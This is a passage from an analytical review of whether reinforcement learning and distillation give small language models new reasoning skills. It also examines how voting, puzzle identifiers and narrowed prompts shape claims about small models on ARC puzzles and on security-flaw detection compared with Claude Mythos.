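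For VibeThinker-3B, an evaluator could start with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at a well-chosen temperature and add help in steps: the best of 20 openings, then RLVR on a few hundred numbers, then a few dozen worked examples, then several hundred. Publishing the AIME26 score after each step would show how much help the base model needs to get close to 94.3. If it got there with a fixed opening, the developers would have brought out a skill that was already in the base model. If it were still far behind after several hundred good examples, the case that VibeThinker-3B acquired a new skill would be much stronger.

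## Can training give a small model a capability it did not have?

Light help recovers little of what distilled small models can do, so training may have added something to them. To show this directly, researchers need to know what the model could do beforehand. A convincing experiment would meet four conditions:

1. The researchers know what the model saw in its earlier training, so they can rule out that it had already learned the skill.
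2. The starting model fails even with many tries.
3. A copy of the model that gets the same training without the key ingredient doesn't gain the skill.
4. The trained model also solves unseen problems that are harder than the ones it practised on.

Developers rarely publish all of a model's training data, so most of these experiments use invented tasks.

The second condition is a difficulty for RLVR, which learns by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a group of attempts teaches the model something only if it contains at least one of each. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

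1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 15%. The chance falls to 1.6% if the success rate is 0.1%, and to zero if the model never succeeds. In that last case, the first successes have to come from something other than repeated attempts at the same problem, and researchers have tried easier problems, partial credit and worked examples.

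### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, started with easier problems. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names like func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function did. The model wrote solutions with the function's code in view, and the researchers then removed the code and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, about 116,000 in all, so it had to learn what each name stood for.

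The researchers then applied RLVR to problems that put one function inside another. For example, if f removes repeated letters and g reverses a string, g(f("balloon")) is "nolab". The model practised on pairs from one group of functions, and the tests used the other group. One control copy had RLVR on single functions only. Another had supervised fine-tuning on its own correct solutions to the same kind of paired problem. These are the scores on unseen problems, in per cent:

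| Functions combined | RLVR on single functions | Fine-tuning on own solutions to pairs | RLVR on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25 | 15 | 64 |
| 3 | near 0 | at most 2.6 | 27 |

The copy used as the first control got about 90% of single functions right. If combining two functions only required doing each correctly, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%. Before RLVR on pairs, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting altogether. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining mistakes were in carrying out a single function.

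On harder problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as the number of attempts rose, as Yue and colleagues had found for ordinary benchmarks.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with basic Countdown training solved 17% of three-number puzzles. RLVR on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RLVR that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although neither used Countdown puzzles. A copy with the same string training but no basic Countdown training failed completely.

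This experiment comes close to meeting the last three conditions but not the first. Llama's general training probably included a lot of code, which often contains nested functions, so the model may already have had some ability to combine them. It also solved about 5% of the three-function problems before RLVR, so the result with five functions is better evidence of a new capability. The fine-tuned control learned only from its own solutions, and good worked examples from another source might have taught it more.

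### A model whose whole training is known

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, dealt with the first condition by training a model from scratch. They invented a grammar with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into certain strings of two to six letters, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. The model, about a hundredth the size of a 4B model, first learned from chains of random single steps. In RLVR, it then had to contract a long string to a single letter and was rewarded only if that letter was correct.

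The model could write at most 256 tokens, which is enough for a step-by-step solution at level 1 but not at higher levels. The researchers trained the model on levels 1 to 3 and tested it on 16 problems at each of levels 1 to 5. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved ten problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After RLVR, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

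It did this by inventing shortcuts. If the grammar contracts "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a". The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step the model wrote. The model first got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training updates and, by about update 12,500, outnumbered single steps. The model also reused shortcuts it had found earlier, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation.

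A control copy, fine-tuned on its own successful attempts, improved faster at first and then stopped. It tried plenty of shortcuts too, but most broke the rules of the grammar. The reward didn't check the steps, so an attempt with an invalid step could still succeed, and fine-tuning copies everything in a successful attempt. RLVR also learns from failures. For any kind of step, its push is proportional to

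share of successful attempts with the step − share of failed attempts with the step

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. RLVR makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in a smaller share of the successes (50%) than of the failures (75%). Fine-tuning on the successes, however, trains the model to copy the shortcut from the two that contain it.

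This experiment comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but its hard levels are hard because of the token limit. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved some of those problems one step at a time. It would probably still have done badly, since 1,024 attempts weren't enough for six of the 16 problems whose solutions did fit. The experiment therefore shows only that RLVR added a shorter way of solving these problems.

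The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logical operations unfamiliar names and taught the model to remove one operation at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fitted within the limit, but rarely solved circuits whose step-by-step solutions exceeded it, even with 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, the model also correctly used a shortcut that training had never shown or required. It replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. However, Qwen's general training must have included logic, so this test does not meet the first condition either.

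Earlier training had to provide both the individual rules and experience of using them in sequence. In a variation on the grammar experiment, contractions appeared about equally often in two models' general training, but one model's training had fewer of them in a row. That model developed far fewer shortcuts during RLVR.

### Partial credit when every attempt fails

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied problems that the starting model never solved. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories. A typical puzzle asks for a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 such puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If we pool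 those 12,800 failures, the model's average success rate was probably below 0.03%.

Ordinary RLVR, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, produced no improvement. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped a little, but the model still almost never wrote a complete solution. The researchers then started training with partial credit and switched to the strict reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%, on unseen puzzles as well. Each training step included 768 attempts, so the model made almost 350,000 before the jump, enough to find successes far too rare to show up in the original test.

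The strict-reward run is a good control because it shows that the warm-up made the difference. It is less certain that the first condition was met. The language was new, so the model could not have seen it in earlier training, but the puzzles resemble finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science. Practice on another family of pattern-matching puzzles also prepared the model for these, while practice on equally hard puzzles about numbers did not. Part of what the model learned may have been how to express a familiar idea in a new language. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the warm-up never led to a complete solution.

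The unseen Manufactoria puzzles were no harder than the practice ones. To test harder problems, Sun and colleagues had the model write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The starting model could already write some of these. After training on six features separately, such as gravity or a moving box, the model solved 60–70% of problems with unseen combinations of two features, up from almost none. Its scores fell to single digits on the hardest versions of the original six types of problem and stayed near zero on problems that needed a different approach, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball's path repeat exactly.

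*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark from an overlapping team, gave a less encouraging result for mathematics. RLVR on separate skills often raised scores on those skills above 69%, but the models seldom combined them successfully, and scores on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in programming because a model can put together separate modules, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect two skills.

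### Training for longer

In ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), Nvidia tried to extend a 1.5B model's reasoning by running RLVR for much longer than usual on a broad mix of tasks. Nvidia reported in 2025 that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it made. Sun and colleagues note that these gains came on tasks the starting model had been bad at, specifically puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. Yang found that ProRL's lead disappeared by 128 attempts on competition mathematics, which the starting model already knew well. Both results can be right, but the training set was so varied that it is hard to tell what produced the gains on the puzzles.

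Du and colleagues looked inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for the effects of longer training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each hidden state into a few features from a long list, here 32 out of 12,288. Using the same list for the starting model and every later checkpoint let them follow each feature through training.

In a 600-step training run, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The features that became more active mostly responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. About 86% of this increase came in the first 50 steps.

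Progress had stalled because the training schedule kept making the updates smaller. When the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps without shrinking the updates, the share of correct answers, in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest gain in reasoning. The gain is uncertain because their error bars imply a test of about 120 problems. The difference is then about 13 problems, which is less than two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

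Du and colleagues also found a group of arithmetic features. Removing them from a trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than a point. The arithmetic features became less active over the course of a solution in the starting model but stayed active in the trained one. Training seems to have taught the model to keep a useful computation going, although forcing the features to stay active in the starting model recovered only 6 of about 34 points. The features were there before RLVR, however, and Du and colleagues didn't check whether the starting model could have solved the extra problems with more tries. They did check 29 problems in another model, and its starting version could solve them with more tries.

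### Learning from a teacher

Distillation doesn't require the student model to succeed on its own first, because a teacher's reasoning can teach it a method it would almost never have found, or a habit such as checking its work. But the student may instead learn only to imitate the style of good reasoning.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), the classic warning about imitation, fine-tuned open models with up to 13B parameters on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the results thought the imitations were often as good as ChatGPT. The models had learned to sound fluent and confident, but in tests of knowledge and skill they had improved little except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily. That exception matters because today's distillation for mathematics provides such heavy coverage, usually with reasoning whose final answers have been checked.

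Even correct reasoning can be hard for a small model to learn from. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reported that models with up to about 3B parameters didn't consistently benefit from training on a strong teacher's long chains of thought. They often learned more from shorter solutions or from a smaller teacher, and mixing long and short solutions worked better than using long ones alone.

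Later results suggest that this is a difficulty rather than a fixed limit. VibeThinker-3B's distillation ended with training on long solutions, which small models supposedly can't use well, but we can't tell how much it learned from them without its scores from before RLVR. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model scored 28.7% on AIME24 in an independent test, which is hard to achieve by imitating style. By contrast, 29 solutions from DeepSeek R1 did little to improve 1.5B and 7B models. The number of worked examples and the student model's earlier training may matter as much as its size.

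The choice of examples also matters. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, tested Qwen3 and Llama models on writing programs from known building blocks. A handful of worked examples taught the models to combine the blocks when no shortcut could solve the examples. Ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the skill but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

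Qu got a different result with the digit-string task, where a few worked examples gave RLVR something to build on. The examples, which a program generated, showed how to mix the two operations. These are the scores on unseen problems before and after RLVR, in per cent:

| Model | Mixed examples | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
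| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

With 100 examples, RLVR raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, so it did more than help the model solve the same problems more reliably. For Qwen3-1.7B with 300 examples, most of the improvement came from the worked examples, before RLVR began.

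Cai and colleagues tried a similar combination on real mathematics, using five models with 7B or 8B parameters. In each of three rounds, the model made 256 attempts at every training problem, and they chose 20 to 43 problems that it solved rarely or never. They trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to these problems, then applied RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, the trained model solved 226. It also failed in 38 cases that the starting model had solved.

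This would be strong evidence if the starting scores were believable. One of the five models, an 8B reasoning model from DeepSeek, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. DeepSeek's older 1.5B model scores above 16.7% with one attempt. The starting models may have run out of tokens or given answers that the marking program couldn't read. If so, some of the "unsolvable" problems became solvable when the models learned to finish within the token limit or write their answers in a readable format. Cai and colleagues also give two pass@1 scores, 63.9 and 46.1, for the same trained model on MATH-500. They didn't train a control copy on the teacher's solutions without RLVR, so the experiment can't show whether the solutions or RLVR extended the model's abilities.

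### Where the two camps agree

Yue and colleagues found that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable, while Yuan and colleagues found that it teaches the model new skills. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, got both results from the same starting model by changing only the difficulty of the problems.

In one study, researchers trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied RLVR with problems from one of four ranges of difficulty, and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right. On problems with up to ten operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems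 and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the starting model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard for the model didn't produce such gains.

The researchers call this middle range the model's edge of competence. Most familiar mathematics problems fall outside it because the base model already solves them within a few hundred attempts, so tests on them tend to show only that training made the model more reliable.

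A model can become able to solve longer problems just by getting more reliable at each step. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right half the time. It solves a two-step problem on 25% of attempts and a 20-step problem about once in a million. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, its success rate on two-step problems roughly triples, to 81%. On 20-step problems it rises from almost zero to 12%, although the model has learned no new kind of step. A jump from zero on long problems is therefore weak evidence of a new method unless a control rules out greater reliability as the explanation. Yuan's copy trained on single functions provided such a control, because it carried out single functions reliably and still failed to combine them.

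The edge of competence also depends on what the model has seen before. Zhang and colleagues put some of the same arithmetic into a second setting, with different objects and wording. RLVR made the skill carry over to this setting when it made up 1% of the general training, even for problems with 20 operations, but not when it made up 0.1% or none. General training used 10 billion tokens, so 1% is about 100 million tokens.

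Some disagreement remains about whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills without worked examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RLVR could help a model solve problems with three to five parts if it had first trained on worked examples with two. Without those examples, RLVR did not help, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the result from Yuan and colleagues. One likely reason is that Yuan's Llama model practised on two-part problems, which it could sometimes solve, while the model in *Select and Improve* started with longer ones. Llama's earlier training on code may also have served as its worked examples.

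Researchers agree more widely that a model needs practice on problems that combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that such practice also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combinations. The same seems to hold for ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4B model whose RLVR training included these joined problems scored 69.4% on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% for one trained only on the originals. This comparison doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the three-part problems with more tries.

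### Is a new combination a new capability?

In nearly all the positive results, the model already had the component skills and training taught it to combine them. Yuan and colleagues think this counts as a new skill. They cite research on human learning, in which people build skills by combining simpler ones and practising until the combination becomes automatic. By this standard, someone who can add and multiply single digits gains a new skill when they learn long multiplication. If combinations didn't count, hardly anything in mathematics or programming would be new, since every proof and program consists of simpler steps.

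Skeptics can reply that models learn a general ability to combine things from general training, and that RLVR may only teach them to apply it to a new set of parts. The near-zero results on problems that need a different approach support this view. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) provides further evidence for it from Countdown puzzles. RLVR helped models solve larger puzzles and use arrangements of operations they hadn't practised, but certain lopsided arrangements stayed difficult. A model that had learned to combine operations in general should have had less trouble with these.

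Abdulsalam and colleagues take a middle position, in which the base model supplies the component skills and reinforcement learning combines them into procedures. This view fits the evidence best. If a model fails a task a thousand times before training and regularly succeeds afterwards, it has changed in a useful way, even if it could already perform every step.

Whether that change counts as acquisition depends on how much help the base model gets in the comparison. Before any RLVR, 100 mixed examples took Qu's Gemma model from no successes in 64 attempts per problem to a pass@1 of 54.8%. An evaluator who allows only sampling would say the model acquired the skill of combining the two operations, while one who also allows light training, such as 100 worked examples, would say the examples elicited it.

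## How much of the result belongs to the model itself?

Testing a model requires a prompt, a sampling method and a program to mark the answers. Some systems add tools, training on the test puzzles' own examples, or a vote among many attempts, as CLR did for VibeThinker-3B. Readers tend to credit the model with the whole system's result, as happened with two widely discussed claims about small models, one about visual puzzles and one about security flaws in software.

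### A 27-million-parameter puzzle solver

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle usually comes with two or three example pairs, in which the same hidden rule turns an input grid into an output grid. In one puzzle, the input has two panels side by side, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both panels. The solver must work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new input. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and solvers usually get two tries, so the standard score is pass@2. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019, and the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025.

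In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27M parameters. Its developers reported a score of 41% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) credits the results to a brain-inspired design in which one part of the network plans slowly while another works quickly on details. It also stresses that the model trained on just 1,000 examples. That figure counts only the 960 original puzzles. The developers made up to 1,000 altered copies of each by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids, so the model trained on roughly two to three million pairs.

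ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, keeps some puzzles off the internet to check such claims. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The 2% is two or three puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't consider meaningful progress. The best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% on a different hidden set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

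The drop from 41% on the 400 public puzzles to 32% on the 100 hidden ones could be due to chance, since the difference has a standard error of about 5 points. The hidden puzzles may also have been harder, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. If the developers had only fitted their model to the public puzzles, ARC Prize would have expected a score of 10% or less on the hidden ones. A score of 32% is impressive for such a small model, but it doesn't show that the brain-inspired design was responsible.

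### Taking the system apart

HRM makes a first attempt at the output grid, feeds the attempt back into the network and revises it, for up to 16 passes in all. It does this for many altered copies of the puzzle, reverses the alterations and takes a vote among the resulting grids. The slow and fast parts of the network both run inside every pass. ARC Prize changed one element at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles:

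| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with 27M parameters in place of HRM's network | Up to about 5 points lower |
| Two passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Doubled |
| Training only on the evaluation puzzles' example pairs | Fell from 41% to 31% |
| 300 altered copies per puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |
| 30 altered copies per puzzle instead of 1,000 | About 4 points lower |

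The transformer is the standard design behind current language models, which makes it a good control for a new design. ARC Prize compared HRM with a transformer that had the same number of parameters, but HRM used more computation per pass, and nobody tuned the transformer's settings. Both differences favour HRM, so its 5-point lead probably overstates what the brain-inspired design contributes.

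The revision loop mattered much more, but mainly during training. When ARC Prize trained HRM with up to 16 passes but allowed it only one at test time, it scored more than 15 points higher than a version trained with one pass. Adding passes at test time made much less difference, so most of the loop's benefit was in the trained parameters.

An ablation measures what a part contributes when all the other parts are in place, so the separate effects needn't add up to the total. HRM and the transformer scored about the same with a single pass, and HRM led only with more passes, so the value of its design depends on the loop. The result may not hold for another system either. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested a pipeline built around language models that also revises its failed attempts. Removing the revision step lowered its score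 by only 0.75 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 0.25. The pipeline already had a good way of choosing among candidate answers, which probably provided much of the same benefit.

Later work has mostly accepted ARC Prize's reading. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) says the gains may come largely from running a network repeatedly, not from HRM's hierarchical design. It points to a simpler successor that matches or beats hierarchical designs with a single small network.

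### Training on the puzzle is allowed, but it changes the claim

In training, HRM receives one input grid at a time, with a single identifier for both the puzzle and the alteration applied to it, and learns to produce the matching output. At test time it receives the new input grid and an identifier from training. It never receives a puzzle's examples together with the test input, so the rule must already be in its parameters.

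HRM can attempt a puzzle only after training on that puzzle's own example pairs. The run on the 100 hidden puzzles took more than nine hours and cost $1.48 per puzzle because it included this training.

Training on the example pairs isn't contamination, because every solver gets them as part of the question and HRM never trains on the output it has to predict. A language model gets the examples in its prompt, while HRM uses them to adjust its parameters. The hidden puzzles also rule out an ordinary leak, since they weren't available online.

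Sapient's training procedure can fit a 27M-parameter network to a given batch of puzzles well enough to solve about a third of them. This is a narrower claim than the one most readers took from the headline, which suggests that the model has learned to reason and can now solve new puzzles. The finished model couldn't even attempt a puzzle written after training, so the score measures the procedure rather than the model. The procedure is still a legitimate entry, because ARC's designers wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

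The experiment with less training data supports this reading. HRM still scored 31%, about three quarters of its original score, without the 400 ordinary training puzzles and 160 others from a related set, so most of its success didn't depend on experience with those puzzles. But what it learned from one of the 400 evaluation puzzles could still help it solve others. ARC Prize compares HRM to an earlier method by Liao and Gu, which starts from scratch on each puzzle and scores 21%. ARC Prize suspects that HRM would also score about 21% if it were trained on each puzzle separately, but didn't have time to check.

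### A thousand votes and a blank identifier

The simpler successor is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7M parameters and also uses identifiers. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested the copy that ARC Prize had published for verification. These are its scores on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, with one final answer per puzzle:

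| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Vote over 1,000 altered copies, correct identifiers | 40.00% |
| One unaltered copy, no vote | 29.25% |
| Vote over 1,000 altered copies, one blank identifier for all | 0.00% |
| Vote over 1,000 altered copies, random identifiers | 0.00% |

The vote added 10.75 points without changing any parameters. Voting works well here because there are many ways to get a grid wrong. Suppose the network produces the correct grid on 30% of the copies and any particular wrong grid on at most 5%. A single pass fails 70% of the time, but a vote over 1,000 copies will almost always pick the correct grid.

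This makes test-time compute a confounder, something other than the model that can account for a difference in scores. If a developer compares TRM's 40% with a rival's single attempt, the gap reflects both the networks' abilities and the effect of 1,000 votes. The developer could use voting for the rival too, compare single passes, or plot each system's score against the compute it used. Each TRM pass takes so little compute that TRM might still win when both systems use the same amount, which the developer could fairly claim as an advantage in efficiency.

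TRM also revises its answer repeatedly, which its developers presented as a form of reasoning. When Roye-Azar and colleagues decoded the answer after each step, the score was already 38.25% after the first step and 40.5% after the fourth. As with HRM, repeated revision may still have helped during training.

The zeros prove that TRM depends completely on the identifier, but they are weak evidence of what the rest of the network can do. With a random identifier, the network presumably applies another puzzle's rule, which is bound to give a wrong answer. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier retrieves something like a stored program, which the network then carries out. They also state that the evaluation identifiers don't overlap with the training identifiers. This is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's account of HRM, whose approach TRM follows, or with Roye-Azar and colleagues'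 own result. A network that had never trained on an identifier should do no better with it than with a random one.

A test on a different ARC model, VARC, separates the two parts better. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) froze the whole network and trained only new identifiers on the examples from unseen puzzles. These identifiers made up less than 0.01% of the model's parameters, yet with them the model solved more than 13% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles on the first try. So the frozen network could carry out the rules of some puzzles it hadn't been trained on, though the paper acknowledges that some of these rules may have been close to ones from its training.

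### BDH-CQ, which reads the examples

In August 2026 the company Pathway announced BDH-CQ, a small ARC model without this limitation. It has 150M parameters and reads a new puzzle's examples when it answers, as a language model does. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass@2 of 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at a computed cost of $0.0007 each. Its training used no identifiers or evaluation examples, and its parameters stay fixed at test time. The best large models had by then reached 97–98% on this benchmark, for about $0.50 to $0.60 per puzzle, according to TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT*.

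One experiment shows directly that BDH-CQ uses the examples. After freezing the model, the developers generated puzzles whose examples defined a new colour code for two to eight colours. The model applied the code correctly to all 96 test inputs. In a separate check on a related benchmark, ConceptARC, they replaced the puzzles' descriptive names with meaningless labels. The model solved 96 of 160 puzzles, compared with 95 under the original names. This rules out help from the names, but the model may still have benefited from training on ConceptARC, which was in its training data.

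Nobody outside Pathway can yet tell how much the design contributed. The training recipe is secret, and the paper doesn't report results for an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. That comparison was the most informative control for HRM. The 29.5% score also comes from a complete system that transforms the inputs, constructs candidate answers and ranks them. At lower settings for internal computation, the score was 27% or 21%.

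The outside checks are weaker than they sound. The paper describes an independent audit, but the auditors are among its co-authors. Pathway (2026) also reports that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, replicated the result, but it lists him among the company's investors and advisers. All the checks on ARC itself used the public puzzles.

The cost isn't settled either. Elsewhere in the paper, Engdahl and colleagues give $0.00265 per puzzle for the standard setting, with the same score of 118 out of 400. Pathway's announcement says BDH-CQ costs about an eleventh as much as a small OpenAI model that scores 34.2%. At the higher figure, it would cost about a third as much.

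### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large model that it released only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model a whole program with its source code, the means to run it, and a short request to find a security flaw. To spread the work, they had a model rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then started a separate copy of Mythos on each of the highest-ranked files. A final copy checked the reports.

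Two of the flaws it found became showcases, one that had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years and a much subtler one that had been in OpenBSD for 27. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

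Within days, the security company AISLE challenged the idea that this required a model like Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reported that small, cheap models had "recovered much of the same analysis". All eight models he tried detected the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which uses 3.6B of its roughly 20B parameters for each token.

The models had much less to do than Mythos. Fort gave them the one function that contained the flaw, explained its role in the system and which data came from outside, and asked for an assessment in a single reply. For the OpenBSD flaw, he also hinted at the behaviour to consider. Even so, only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the full explanation, and one other gave part of it. Fort calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He says he isn't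 denying Mythos's abilities, only the idea that they are exclusive to it.

### Repaired code as a control

A model that answers "yes, there is a flaw" to everything will detect every flaw. After Fort's article appeared, a reader gave GPT-OSS-20B the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions and added the results to the article:

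| Model | Flaw detected in the original | False alarms on the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The models detected the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. The three models in the bottom rows gave the same verdict on both versions, so their perfect detection rate is no evidence that they understood the code. GPT-OSS-120B did distinguish the two versions, but random guessing on the repaired code would also get three out of three one time in eight.

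False alarms matter even more in a real search, where nearly all the code is sound. If a share b of functions contain a flaw, and a model flags flawed functions at rate s and sound ones at rate f, then the share of its reports that are correct is

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose one function in a thousand has a flaw. With s = 1 and f = 12/18, only about one report in 670 would be correct. The true share is probably higher, because a repaired function looks much more like a flawed one than ordinary code does. But even with f at 5%, there would be about 50 false alarms for each real flaw.

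One negative case isn't enough to measure f. Fort had also tested more than 25 models on a short piece of code that looks dangerous but is harmless. GPT-OSS-20B got it right and GPT-OSS-120B got it wrong, the reverse of their results on the repaired function. The harmless code came from a well-known test that the models had almost certainly seen in training.

### Recognizing a flaw and finding one

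Critics also objected that Fort had already done the hardest part by choosing the function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) argues that finding an unknown flaw is far harder than confirming a known one. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, tested five models eight times each, first with the whole file that contained the flaw and then with the function alone. The prompt simply asked them to find the vulnerability. For the FreeBSD flaw, these are the numbers of runs in which a model's main finding was in the correct function and explained at least part of how the flaw worked:

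| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 2 or 3 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Semgrep's two tables show different results for DeepSeek R1, and according to its text, the model had no successes. Opus 4.6 scored zero when given the whole file, but in seven runs it named the correct function after first reporting something else. When given only the function, Gemini flagged it every time but did not explain the flaw.

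The models and the basic request stayed the same, so the test isolates the effect of narrowing the search. That effect was large even for models much bigger than most of Fort's. Semgrep's main finding, that no model found either flaw without very revealing hints, depends on strict grading, because GPT-5.4 came fairly close in two whole-file runs. Semgrep also didn't test repaired files, and giving a model the right file still removes most of the search.

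David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a similar test with more help for the models. They took six flaws linked to Mythos, supplied the right file or files for each, and let the models search the code with tools. Each model had three attempts per flaw:

| Model | Flaws reported | Correct target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 5 of 18 attempts |
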